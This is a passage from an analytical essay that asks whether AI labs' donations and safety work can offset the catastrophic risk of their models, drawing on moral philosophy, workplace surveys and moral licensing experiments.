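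As with Hill's buttons, she could skip the steak and make the gift anyway, and a consequentialist who wants the best outcome will tell her to. Good deeds she has already done can't justify the steak either, because their results are the same whether or not she eats it, so they don't affect the comparison. The same applies to a lab's owner who gave a fortune to hospitals last year and is now deciding whether to train the next model. The hospitals benefit either way, so the only question is whether training the model makes things better or worse from here.

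Some consequentialists disagree about which alternatives count. Actualists compare an act with what the person would really do otherwise. If the diner would keep her $50 unless she felt guilty about a steak, eating the steak leads to a better outcome. Askell has some sympathy with this view. In her example, someone knows he will fall asleep before grading his students' papers if he goes to the movies, so he shouldn't go, even though he could in principle do both. John and colleagues grant that actualists can permit offsetting, but only when the person is nearly certain not to do the good deed otherwise and cannot simply do it now. One reader of Alexander's post thought the offset murderer resembled a hostage-taker who will release the malaria victims only if he is allowed to commit the murder.

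A theory described by Foerster in *Moral Offsetting* would have suited Swaggi better. Under this theory, a person must do enough good over a whole lifetime, and everything he does is permissible if the total is high enough. The problem is that someone far above the required total would be permitted to burn down an occupied house, as long as he stayed above it. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022) defended the more modest view that past or future efforts for others can make some harming permissible, because morality doesn't require people to spend their whole lives minimising the harm they do. Such efforts still might not excuse breaching a duty owed to a particular person.

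Askell worries that consequentialists have only practical reasons for refusing to let people offset grave wrongs. She lists three. The worse the act, the less likely it is that doing it and offsetting it is the best available option. A society that tolerated such offsetting would be a terrible place. And someone who regularly offsets grave wrongs will probably do more harm than someone who tries to behave well. These are good reasons in the actual world, but Alexander's millionaire shows that a hypothetical case can be set up so that they don't apply.

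A consequentialist cannot recommend both making the gift and avoiding the harm when the harmful act earns the money for the gift. In a note, John and colleagues give the example of a business traveller who can earn the money for a donation only by taking the flight. They expect such cases to be uncommon and regard them as choosing the lesser evil, not as offsetting. For gifts from AI fortunes, though, this is the normal case, because the money comes from building AI. A founder can then argue that there would be no hospitals without the models, and a consequentialist has to weigh the hospitals against the risk from the models. This argument covers only money he has yet to make, because if his shares are already worth billions, he can sell them, pay for the hospitals and stop building.

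### A debt to someone in particular

John Broome distinguishes duties of justice, which we owe to particular people, from the duty of goodness, a duty to make the world better that we owe to nobody in particular. Berkey points out in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* that the duty not to harm, on which Stefánsson based his objection about storms, is a duty of justice in Broome's sense.

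Broome's defence of carbon offsets does not support offsetting with unrelated good works. In a passage that *Carbon Offsetting* quotes, he reasons that someone who removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as he emits does no harm by his emissions, and therefore no injustice. A traveller who gave to a malaria charity instead would leave the gas in the air. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, accepts offsets that move climate harms from some people to others, but the schemes he defends also remove greenhouse gases or prevent their release.

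Kant's ethics, on Foerster's reading, leaves slightly more room for offsetting. Kant thought we must help others sometimes, but not on every occasion, so having helped Gail can make it permissible not to help Ben. But he allowed no such latitude in the duty never to treat a person merely as a means, so being generous elsewhere does not make it permissible to violate that duty.

One person can meet another's obligation. John and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Victor Tadros in which two wrongdoers swap victims because each is better placed to compensate the other's. Both victims are compensated in that arrangement, but when a lab gives to a malaria charity, nobody takes over what it owes to everyone else.

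Berkey offers the best argument for spending the money elsewhere. In Berkey's example, Jennifer's car emits a gas that can cause cancer in people who live close to the road. She enjoys aimless drives and has taken five in the past year through a rich neighbourhood, which raised each resident's risk of cancer by about a hundredth of a percentage point. For $1,000 she could remove the gas. She could also spend the $1,000 on removing the same amount from a poor neighbourhood where people breathe far more of it, or give it to a malaria charity. Berkey thinks the rich residents would have no good complaint if she helped the poor, since they have advantages they would not have in a just society.

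That seems right, but Berkey takes the driving as given and asks only what Jennifer should do next. He says she has wronged the residents and probably owes them an apology. He does not suggest that a donation entitles her to a sixth drive. The case is also a poor match for a global catastrophe, which would kill the poorest people in the world along with the richest.

### Fifty cents in advance

Most of these objections would no longer apply if everyone exposed to the risk had agreed to it. But a lab can't obtain the consent of eight billion people, many of them children, and a majority could not consent for the rest. Contractualists therefore ask what each person could reasonably be expected to accept, and they hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. They weigh each person's objection separately, so the slight discomfort of ten million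 people cannot add up to a reason for killing one person.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers what this view implies about payment. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths and get no benefit from flying, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of a severe injury from falling aircraft parts. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm when debris hits him. A payment of $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The people who benefit from air travel could promise that sum to anyone who gets hurt, or give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing more. With ten injuries expected, either scheme costs $5 million.

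Contractualists who judge a policy by people's prospects beforehand have no reason to prefer the first scheme, since both are worth 50 cents to each person. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, they would have to prefer the second. Yet it would be callous to tell a man who has just lost his arm that he has already received his 50 cents. Endörfer concludes that we should judge from the position of whoever ends up injured. Air travel is then acceptable if victims are fully compensated afterwards. But someone who points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger acts wrongly even if he pays all the bills.

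Both of Endörfer's schemes compensate the people under the flight path, unlike a donation to an unrelated charity. Neither works if the harm is death, which he thinks no payment can make up for. He thinks we should prohibit the flights if debris were sure to kill a few farmers like Jeb and the passengers would lose only convenience by staying on the ground. He makes an exception where the same activity saves more people than it kills. We let ambulances run red lights because the patients saved outnumber the pedestrians killed, but we would not let them do it to deliver cold medicine. A donor whose gifts depend on his AI company might claim this exception, but an ambulance saves people by speeding, whereas his gifts would need only the company's profits.

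Endörfer's prohibition does not clearly apply to AI. He reserves it for activities that are nearly certain to kill someone, and a technology with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone will most likely kill nobody. Below his threshold, he leaves open how far to discount the harm. Taken literally, his view would require grounding aircraft to save a handful of farmers but give no firm answer about a risk to the whole species. Contractualists who assess prospects beforehand are stricter in this case, because every person faces a 1 per cent chance of death, ten thousand times Jeb's chance of injury.

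If everyone dies, nobody is left to compensate. Any compensation would have to come in advance, reach everyone, and be large enough that people could reasonably accept the risk.

### The price of a percentage point

Suppose none of these objections holds, and a life saved by a donation fully offsets a life put at risk. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If saving a life costs $5,000, a lab would have to give $400 billion to offset them. A gift of $25 billion would save 5 million lives, enough to offset an added risk of about 0.06 of a percentage point, or 1 in 1,600. The 1 per cent risk and the $5,000 are illustrative assumptions. At the $3,340 per life that Alexander used, offsetting a full percentage point would cost about $267 billion, or nearly $27 trillion with his hundredfold safety margin.

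In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders proposes a stricter standard than breaking even. He worked at OpenAI for three years on controlling future AI systems, and resigned after losing confidence in its leadership. He argues that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, provided the estimators are confident that they have not made a tenfold error. He wants independent reviewers to check the case and the decision to rest on the broadest legitimate authority available, which at a minimum means involving people with no conflict of interest.

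Saunders was writing about the benefits of AI systems, not about donations, but his margin is easy to apply to the trade. The required gift is

*p* × *N* × *c* × *m*,

where *p* is the added chance of catastrophe, *N* is the number of people it would kill, *c* is the cost of saving a life, and *m* is the margin.

| Added chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Gift needed to break even | Gift needed with a tenfold margin |
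|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | $400 billion | $4 trillion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | $40 billion | $400 billion |
| 0.0625% | 5 million | $25 billion | $250 billion |

With the tenfold margin, $25 billion would cover a risk of only 1 in 16,000. Saunders might reject even the second row at any price. He says that a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test, which some scientists had feared might ignite the atmosphere.

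The sum also leaves out a good deal, some of which favors the lab. It omits the models' direct benefits, such as helping to find new medicines. It also attributes all the added risk to the lab, which overstates the lab's responsibility if competitors would have created part of that risk anyway.

Most of the other omissions make the trade look cheaper than it is. Malaria kills fewer than a million people a year, so a donor trying to save 80 million lives would soon run out of those that can be saved for $5,000 each and have to pay more for the rest. The calculation counts only people now alive, although extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. It also treats the 1 per cent risk as known, when estimates of the danger from AI could easily be wrong by more than the tenfold error that worries Saunders.

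The figure of 80 million expected deaths also obscures the only two possible outcomes, which are that nobody dies or that everybody does. If the catastrophe comes, it kills the people whom the donation saved along with everyone else, so the donation compensates for the risk only if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

Finally, $400 billion divided among 8 billion people is $50 each. Like Jeb's 50 cents, this is a small probability multiplied by a price. Few people would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying for $50, and under this arrangement most people would not receive the money. The figure is so low because it is based on the cost of saving a life in a very poor country, which has nothing to do with how much people value their own lives.

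### Credit for the giver

Even if a donation cannot make the risk permissible, it might still improve the donor's standing, and strictly, that is all someone making the ledger excuse claims. According to Foerster, a good deed offsets the wrongness of a bad one if doing both is permissible, and it offsets the blame if doing both leaves you no worse a person than doing neither. He thinks a good deed can offset blame even if it never offsets wrongness, depending on why the person did it.

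Foerster's example is Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. Foerster relies on an account of praise on which people deserve credit for a good act only to the extent that they did it for the reasons that make it good. Jeff's donation is good because it helps animals. If he gives only to keep his own moral record clean, he deserves no credit that could offset the blame. If he gives because he doesn't want to leave the world worse than he found it, he is at least partly concerned with the animals and deserves some credit. A very generous act can make up for mixed motives. Someone who donates a kidney to a stranger, mostly to clear his conscience but partly out of kindness, might earn enough credit to outweigh the blame for eating a good deal of meat.

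A founder who gives away a fortune because he cares about people dying of malaria may deserve admiration, whatever his company is doing. A company that gives to have an answer for its critics deserves much less. Outsiders can seldom see the motive, but it is a bad sign if the donor mentions the gift mainly when someone asks about the risk.

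## Interviews and surveys: who uses the ledger excuse

Klockars found the ledger excuse by interviewing one man, Swaggi, at length. This is a good way to discover an excuse, because Swaggi could explain in his own words how a kindness to one person was supposed to make up for a theft from another. But we can't learn from one man's account how common the excuse is, even among fences, or whether Swaggi would have bought fewer stolen goods without it. He may have had his two columns in mind when he bought stolen goods, or he may have worked them out when Klockars, who was writing a book about him, asked him to explain himself.

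Surveys can reach more people, though many lump several excuses together. Two studies of office workers measured the ledger separately.

### Unpaid overtime and private browsing

Lim (2002), in *The IT way of loafing on the job*, surveyed 188 working adults in Singapore about "cyberloafing", using an employer's internet access during office hours for private browsing and e-mail. Their average age was about 30, and just over half worked in information technology. Lim recruited them online, partly through newsgroups, and concedes that people who answer such a survey may also be those who tend to cyberloaf.

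To measure acceptance of the ledger excuse, she asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that personal browsing at work was acceptable in certain circumstances. These included having to work extra time to get the job done and having a boss who demanded excessive work. The average answer was 3.26, slightly toward agreement, so the excuse is not limited to career criminals.

People who accepted the excuse also reported more private browsing. The correlation was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so acceptance accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in reported browsing. Lim's full statistical model produces a much higher figure, 0.70. Such models allow for imprecise questionnaires, but the usual correction would raise 0.39 only to about 0.44, so the raw correlation is the safer guide.

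Lim proposes that unfair treatment leads employees to adopt the excuse, which then leads them to browse. But resentment could produce both separately, since a worker with a grievance may browse more and also agree with any statement that puts the employer in the wrong. The statistics Lim reports show that a rival model, in which unfair treatment leads directly to browsing and the excuse has no role, also fits the data. She kept her own model because the rival was not significantly better. Her published correlations imply that accepting the excuse and browsing would still correlate at about 0.27 among people who felt equally fairly rewarded, which suggests that the excuse adds something to the explanation.

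This excuse also differs from Swaggi's. Lim's employees were claiming a debt, because the employer who lost time to their browsing had already received their unpaid overtime. One of the 20 respondents in her focus groups thought private browsing was wrong in principle but called it "a type of payment in kind". That person may have had a fair point, whereas the shopkeeper owed Swaggi nothing. Another interviewee described browsing as a way of hitting back at an unappreciative boss, which is revenge and involves no good deed.

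Betts, Setterstrom and colleagues later found that the ledger also predicted whether workers intended to cyberloaf (*Explaining Cyberloafing Through a Theoretical Integration of Theory of Interpersonal Behavior*).

### Good employees and weak passwords

Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, came closer to Swaggi's version. They studied employees who break their company's information security rules. They first asked security experts in Finnish organizations which breaches were most common, then used the 54 replies to write three short stories. In one, a manager copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, onto an unencrypted USB drive to work while travelling. In the others, an employee shares a password with a co-worker and a manager leaves her computer logged in for colleagues. Respondents estimated the chance that they would do the same.

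The study was part of a larger line of work that included Vance's doctoral dissertation, *Why do employees violate IS security policies?* (2010). The dissertation tested neutralization and two other theories on a combined 1,423 professionals in seven organizations.

Respondents could agree with Siponen and Vance's three ledger statements without holding a grievance against their employer. They said how far they felt that their general obedience to the security policy, their good job performance, or their hard work "compensates for" an occasional violation. Someone who agrees has admitted the violation and weighed it against a good record. The employer gets most of the benefit of that record and bears much of the risk of the violation. But if Pekka loses the drive, his customers may suffer too, though his hard work has done nothing for them.

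Siponen and Vance measured five other excuses as well, which makes it possible to see how distinctive the ledger is.

| Excuse | Correlation with intending to break the rule | Correlation with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Necessity | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | 0.55 | – |
| Denial of injury | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | 0.45 | 0.58 |
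| Denial of responsibility | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The ledger predicts intentions better than expected punishment does, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with −0.28. But the last column shows that people who accept the ledger tend to accept everything else on the list. The appeal to higher loyalties, for example, was measured with statements that breaking the policy is all right if it gets the job done. The published figures imply that among employees who agreed equally with those statements, the ledger's correlation with intentions would fall to about 0.17. Most of the ledger's apparent effect may therefore be a general readiness to make excuses. The criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes warned in 2005 that the heavy overlap among the techniques may explain why research on them gives inconsistent results, and Kaptein and van Helvoort repeat the warning.

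It is also easier to agree with an excuse on a questionnaire than to come up with it. In a Finnish dissertation on the same kind of rule-breaking, Vestman concluded that employees do not necessarily use neutralization techniques to justify their security breaches.

### Executives after their convictions

Office workers who browse the web are very different from executives whose decisions endanger outsiders. For *Boiling the Frog Slowly*, Suh, Sweeney and colleagues (2018) interviewed a more comparable group of 13 former senior finance executives whom American prosecutors had charged in major accounting frauds. Their companies had average revenues of more than eight billion dollars a year. Five of the executives had made plea bargains and cooperated, and courts had convicted the other eight and sent them to prison.

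Suh and colleagues found five kinds of explanation in the interviews. Some executives followed what people around them treated as acceptable, some went along with a superior's request, some felt loyal to a close inner group, and some deliberately decided to help the company. In the fifth kind, the fraud grew by accident out of attempts to repair a chaotic accounting system. None of the five was the ledger excuse, in which an executive might say that he was a good man despite the false accounts because he had built hospitals or saved thousands of jobs.

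This is weaker evidence against the excuse than it may seem. Suh and colleagues wanted to know how the executives had become involved, and charitable giving doesn't answer that question. They might have heard more about good works if they had asked whether the executives still thought of themselves as decent people. The executives also had easier replies available. Three still denied any wrongdoing despite their convictions, and people who admit no wrongdoing don't need good works to offset it. That fits Kaptein and van Helvoort's ordering of the excuses.

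Sellmann (2024) interviewed 20 white-collar criminals and found that relationships at work affected both their decisions and the justifications they used. But it is hard to find good evidence that convicted executives cite charity or public service as a counterweight to their crimes. Researchers have documented the ledger excuse mainly among people using the office internet.

### Before the act or after it

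Lim asked about the excuse and the browsing in a single questionnaire, and she acknowledges that such data can't show which caused which. One employee might have decided that overtime entitled her to some browsing and then started. Another might have browsed for months, felt uneasy, and then noticed how much overtime she did. Both would give the same answers. Siponen and Vance also measured excuses and intentions at the same time, and the executives were looking back years later.

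This is the main weakness of research on neutralization generally. Maruna and Copes reviewed five decades of it in 2005 and concluded, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), that neutralizations are common among offenders but their causal role remains in dispute. *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt* (Ljubicic, 2018) recounts Robert Agnew's earlier objection, from 1994, that some techniques are very hard to measure and that offenders may develop them only after the offence.

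Maruna and Copes thought that criminologists had expected too much of the theory by using it to explain why people start offending. They asked how someone can neutralize an act he has not yet committed. They thought excuses had more to do with whether people continue or stop, which fits Minor's finding that an excuse mattered more among students who had already misbehaved. But Pekka can expect to feel guilty about copying the database and talk himself out of the feeling before he touches the drive, and Sykes and Matza's theory requires no more foresight than that.

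Following the same people over time can help show whether excuses come before the behaviour they excuse. Morris and Copes (2012), in *Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship*, repeatedly surveyed a group of young people in Denver. Accepting excuses predicted delinquency more strongly than delinquency predicted accepting excuses, although the pattern varied with the type of offence. This is some of the better evidence that an excuse can come first, but it concerns young people and excuses in general, so we can infer little from it about the ledger excuse among professionals.

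A similar study of the ledger would need at least two surveys, and preferably more, because the researcher has to compare two influences:

later conduct = *a* × earlier excuse + *b* × earlier conduct

later excuse = *c* × earlier excuse + *d* × earlier conduct

If *a* is large, people who accept the excuse later behave worse than others with the same past behavior. If *d* is large, people adopt the excuse to fit what they have already done. To study private browsing, a researcher could survey new employees before they get internet access and later check the company's logs rather than rely on self-reports. The survey would also have to measure rival excuses and feelings of unfair treatment. Even then, a bad manager might make someone resentful at once and idle several months later, which would make the excuse seem to cause the idleness. Experiments that randomly assign the good deed avoid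 this problem.

Good deeds can also follow bad ones. *How Leaders Compensate for Time Theft* (2025) combines an experiment using written scenarios with a field study in several waves. Managers who wasted working time often felt guilty and believed they had lost moral credits, which good deeds are supposed to earn and bad deeds use up. They then made up for it by helping others more. A single survey could not distinguish managers who help others to make amends from those who help first and then feel entitled to slack off. Similarly, a lab that expanded its safety team soon after a risky release might be making amends or preparing for the next release.

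### When the two columns belong to different teams

Swaggi did both the good and the bad deeds in his ledger himself. At a frontier lab, one team may spend a year teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons while another team makes the next model more capable. The survey questions don't cover this arrangement, because Siponen and Vance asked about "my hard work" and Lim asked about extra work the respondent had done.

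Suppose a capabilities engineer says that he sleeps well because his company has an excellent safety team. He did none of the safety work, so he can't mean that the good he has done outweighs the harm. He may mean that his colleagues will make the model safe, which is a claim of mitigation and could be true. Or he may mean that safety is their responsibility and not his, which is closer to Sykes and Matza's denial of responsibility. If he simply feels better because he belongs to a company that does good things, he is taking moral credit for his colleagues' work.

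A safety researcher at the same company can keep a more conventional ledger, in which both the good and the harm are her own. Her presence may help the company recruit staff and reassure customers, and so build more capable models, but she can admit this and reply that her research does more good than her presence does harm. The chief executive's position is even closer to Swaggi's, because he decides how much money and computing power each team receives. He earns less credit, though, if he approved the safety research only because his staff threatened to leave.

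It is less obvious that the company itself can keep a ledger, since it has no guilt to relieve. But its managers can make decisions as if one team's good work made up for another team's risks. Suppose a committee agrees to release a model with weaker safeguards than usual, partly because the company has published valuable safety research that year. The research does not make this model safer, but it affected the decision, so the committee kept a ledger even if none of its members felt guilty. If the chief executive mentions the research to journalists but it never affects a release, the company is using the ledger only to defend its reputation. Minutes and internal messages could show which is happening, and interviews might if people were candid.

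Engineers can also pick up excuses from colleagues instead of inventing their own. Lim describes earlier research on nurses who took supplies and over-the-counter drugs from their hospitals. Their justifications had spread from colleague to colleague until they were common throughout the workplace. A lab's staff, including those who have never worked on safety, could pick up the company's account of its good works in the same way.

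Nobody appears to have published interviews or surveys on whether frontier lab staff are more comfortable with their employer's capabilities work because of its safety work. Existing questionnaires would need careful adaptation, because an engineer who agreed that "our safety work compensates for the risks of our models" might mean only that the safeguards work. It would be better to describe safety research that left the company's own models unchanged and ask whether it made the next release easier to accept. Researchers would have to ask safety and capabilities staff separately, before and after a release, and include people who had resigned, since those least convinced by the excuse may already have left.

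## Experiments: does a good deed license a bad one?

Surveys can't easily show whether an excuse comes before the conduct it excuses. An experimenter can settle the order by randomly choosing who gets the chance to do something good, then giving everyone the same chance to do something bad. If the people who did the good deed behave worse than the rest, the deed is the likely cause. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments of this kind to test the moral licensing hypothesis.

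Licensing and the ledger excuse can each occur without the other. But if licensing is real, a lab's safety work, which the excuse counts as credit, could lead its people to take risks they would otherwise have refused.

### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have two main explanations of why licensing might happen. The older one is that good deeds earn moral credits, which bad deeds use up. A man who gave blood in the morning may know that he shouldn't park in a disabled space, but do it anyway because he feels his donation has earned him some leeway. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) traces this explanation to work by Nisan in 1990.

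The other explanation is that good deeds act as moral credentials, which make a later doubtful act look innocent. Suppose a manager has promoted several women. When he passes over another, it never occurs to him that he might be sexist. His record has changed how the decision looks to him, and perhaps to his colleagues, but he hasn't spent any moral credit.

Only moral credits fit the ledger excuse, because Swaggi admitted his bad deeds. Someone relying on moral credentials doesn't think he has done anything wrong, so he has nothing to offset. He is closer to the people Sykes and Matza described, who dispute some part of the charge.

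Suppose a lab's managers skip a planned safety test. If they know this is a lapse but feel that a year of good research has earned them one, they are using credits. If they don't see it as a lapse because they think of themselves as the careful company, they are relying on credentials. Credits should be able to excuse any kind of lapse, however blatant, until they run out. Credentials don't necessarily run out, but they should work best when the later act could have an innocent explanation and is in the same area as the good one. For example, a record of promoting women is weak evidence that a manager is honest about his expenses.

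### The cement company's salesman

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, began this line of research with a two-page anonymous questionnaire for Princeton students. Some students judged whether five statements about women, such as "Most women are not really smart", were right or wrong. Others judged the same statements about "some" women, which are harder to reject. The first group rejected an average of 4.15 statements and the second 2.49, so the first group had more chance to show that they weren't sexist. A third group saw no statements.

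Everyone then imagined running a small cement company in New Jersey that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured men. Men who had judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the "some" statements and 4.6 for men who had seen neither. The statements made no difference among women, perhaps because women found them insulting. Monin and Miller also asked 39 more men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. Reading the statements this way had no effect, which suggests that rejecting them is what mattered.

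In their second experiment, some participants first had the chance to choose a woman or a black applicant for one job. They were then more willing to say that a second job suited a man or a white person. In the third, people with good records spoke more freely even when their audience didn't know about those records.

These experiments are cleverly designed, but they test credentials, not whether people use a good deed to offset something they know is wrong. A student who says that haggling with foremen suits a man may be giving his honest opinion, and Monin and Miller think that rejecting the sexist statements freed him to give it.

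Later attempts to repeat the experiments have gone badly. Psychologists usually report such results as an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average with the good deed − average without it) / standard deviation.

Here a positive *d* means that people behave worse after the good deed. If scores follow a bell curve and *d* is 0, a random person from the good-deed group has a 50 per cent chance of behaving worse than a random person from the other group. Monin and Miller originally found a *d* of 0.87, which makes the chance 73 per cent. Ferguson and colleagues report that when a group of laboratories repeated the work with more than 3,000 people, *d* was 0.15, which makes the chance 54 per cent.

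*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second experiment with 932 Americans. In the ethnicity scenario the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on which participants were counted. In the gender scenario it was reversed, between −0.50 and −0.38, so people who had been able to establish a credential were less inclined to express a preference that might look prejudiced.

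In a review published with Chambers (2024), *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, the psychologist Štěpán Bahník suggests that attitudes may have changed since 2001. Participants twenty years ago may have felt that they were choosing an outstanding black or female applicant despite the applicant's race or sex, whereas participants now may feel that they are choosing the applicant because of it. The choice may therefore no longer work as a credential. If so, the failure is stronger evidence against this way of producing licensing than against licensing itself. But an effect that depends so heavily on attitudes at the time would be a poor basis for predictions about companies.

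### Nine kind words and a factory filter

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin came closer to testing credits in 2009. They proposed that people balance their sense of moral worth against what they give up by doing good, so they feel free to do less good when they feel virtuous and obliged to do more when they feel guilty. They had students copy out nine words, which were flattering, unflattering or neutral depending on the group, and then use them in a short story about themselves.

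In one experiment, the students could then pledge a small donation to charity. In another, they imagined managing a factory that gave off toxic gases. All the manufacturers in the industry had agreed to run filters 60 per cent of the time, but running them cost money, and each student had to decide how long to run theirs. Students who had written flattering stories pledged less money and ran the filters for less time.

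The factory manager is about the closest match in this research to the head of an AI lab, because he decides how much to spend on protecting outsiders from his own plant. The estimated effects were large, at 0.62 for the donations and 0.59 for the filters. But each group had only 14 to 17 students, and the margins of error ran from slightly below zero to about 1.3, so the data were consistent with anything from no effect to an enormous one.

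Blanken and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated the donation task with 105 students in the Netherlands and the filter task with 150, then gave both tasks to 940 Americans online. None of the three attempts showed licensing. When they combined their results with those of the two original experiments, the effect size fell to *d* = 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero.

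The method had a weakness, because in each attempt roughly half of the participants ignored the instructions, either by writing about somebody else or by using the words in a negative way ("I am neither a very caring nor compassionate individual"). Blanken and colleagues looked separately at the people who had followed the instructions and still found no licensing. In the online experiment, people who had written unflattering stories offered more to charity than either of the other groups, much like the managers who wasted working time and then made amends by helping others.

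### Ninety-one studies, then the corrections

One failed replication can be due to chance, so researchers also pool experiments in a meta-analysis. Blanken's group published the first on licensing in 2015, covering 91 studies with 7,397 participants. The average *d* was 0.31, which means that a person who has done a good deed behaves worse than one who hasn't about 59 per cent of the time. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) reports almost the same average, 0.32, from 106 results.

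Pooling studies helps only if they are representative of all the experiments run. Journals prefer striking results, and researchers who find no effect may never write up the experiment, so the average effect in published studies tends to be too large. Blanken's group had already noticed that published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the larger collection with two corrections. Small studies need large effects to look convincing, so the first correction examines whether smaller studies report larger effects and uses that trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second correction estimates how often unconvincing results go unpublished and adjusts the average accordingly. It gave 0.18,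 which is small but distinguishable from zero. Kuper and Bott warn that −0.05 may be too low and 0.18 too high, so their work is best read as placing the average effect between zero and a little over half of the first estimate.

Ferguson and colleagues found a different fault in the earlier collections. Both were biased towards licensing because they included only experiments whose researchers had predicted it. They left out many others in which researchers had asked people to do something good and then measured what they did next, but had expected more good behaviour and published under a different topic.

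After adding the missing work, Ferguson and colleagues had 217 results from 31,242 people. Licensing appeared reliably when the later behaviour was something bad, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25, but not when researchers measured how much good people did. For a lab, releasing a dangerous model is a bad act, whereas spending less on the next safety project is mostly a failure to do good, so the evidence gives more reason to worry about the release.

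Their largest effect went the other way. Salespeople and charities have long known that someone who agrees to a small request is more likely to agree to a bigger one. In a 1979 experiment, people who helped to promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up as donors than people who hadn't been asked to help. Across experiments like this, the effect was −0.44, meaning that one good deed led to more. A lab that accepts a modest safety commitment might therefore find the next one harder to refuse, but these experiments also involved individuals, and someone would have to ask the lab for the second commitment.

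It is still unclear why good deeds sometimes lead to more good deeds and sometimes to fewer. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (Mullen and Monin, 2016) reviewed the conditions that seemed to matter. People tend to stay consistent when they connect a good deed with their values, and tend to slacken when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. On this view, an engineer who finishes a safety evaluation because she cares about the people at risk should be less likely to cut a corner the next week than one who is pleased to have completed all twelve tests. But many of the experiments reviewed compared good deeds only with bad ones, with no neutral group. If people donate less after recalling a kindness than after recalling a cruelty, recalling the kindness may have reduced their giving, or recalling the cruelty may have increased it.

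### Who was watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They suspected that licensing depends on reputation. Someone who has just shown other people that he is decent can behave slightly less decently in front of them, because they will probably give him the benefit of the doubt. He doesn't have that leeway if nobody saw the good deed.

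A meta-analysis of 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants, compared those in which someone could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After correcting for publication bias, it estimated a licensing effect of 0.51 when someone was watching, such as an experimenter to whom participants gave their answers directly, and about zero when nobody was. Over the past two decades psychologists have moved much of their work online, where participants answer alone, which could explain why so many recent replications find no effect.

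The figure of 0.51 needs some caution. It is based on 11 results from 546 people, and its range of uncertainty runs from zero to 0.79, though it held up in five of six checks with different statistical assumptions. No one assigned the presence of an audience at random, so the experiments with an audience may also differ from the others in some other way. Monin and Miller's third experiment also does not fit the explanation well, because its participants spoke more freely to people who did not know about their good record.

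In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues tested the field by rerunning its studies, which a meta-analysis cannot do. They drew the studies at random from about 110 suitable ones, committed to a method of analysis in advance, and used two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Twenty-two doctoral students in a seminar at Berkeley did most of the work. Some studies made more than one claim, so there were 25 findings to check.

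| Result | Original studies | Repeated studies |
|---|---|---|
| Worse behaviour after a good deed | 73% | 8% |
| Better behaviour after a good deed | 4% | 20% |
| No clear difference | 24% | 72% |

The 8 per cent amounts to two findings, one of them borderline. Better behaviour after a good deed was more than twice as common as worse behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues also calculated that if the true effects were as small as the ones they found, a typical original study would have had only an 11 per cent chance of detecting them. Studies that weak should usually fail, so a 73 per cent success rate suggests that the failures went unpublished.

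All of the repeated studies ran online, so Rotella and colleagues would expect them to find little licensing. The audit therefore doesn't refute licensing in front of an audience. It counts much more strongly against the idea that people keep a private balance of good deeds and draw on it when tempted, because such a balance should work just as well when someone is alone at a laptop.

This counts against the form of moral credits most like Swaggi's ledger, where he kept the books himself and was satisfied with the total. If licensing needs an audience, the good deed works by making other people more tolerant. The evidence doesn't support credentials either, which should work best when the later act could have an innocent explanation. Rotella and colleagues found no difference between ambiguous acts and plainly wrong ones, and they leave open whether credits, credentials or both are at work.

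### When the employer does the good deed

In nearly all of these experiments, the same person does the good deed and the bad one. At a lab, different people often do them, as when a capabilities engineer takes comfort from the safety team. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) comes closer to this arrangement. In this natural field experiment, List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers for a real job and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

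The news increased the number of workers who shirked their main duties, at the employer's expense, by 24 per cent. This is a relative increase, so if 100 workers in a thousand would have shirked anyway, 124 would shirk after hearing about the charity. List and Momeni compared several versions of the announcement and concluded that the pattern fitted moral licensing.

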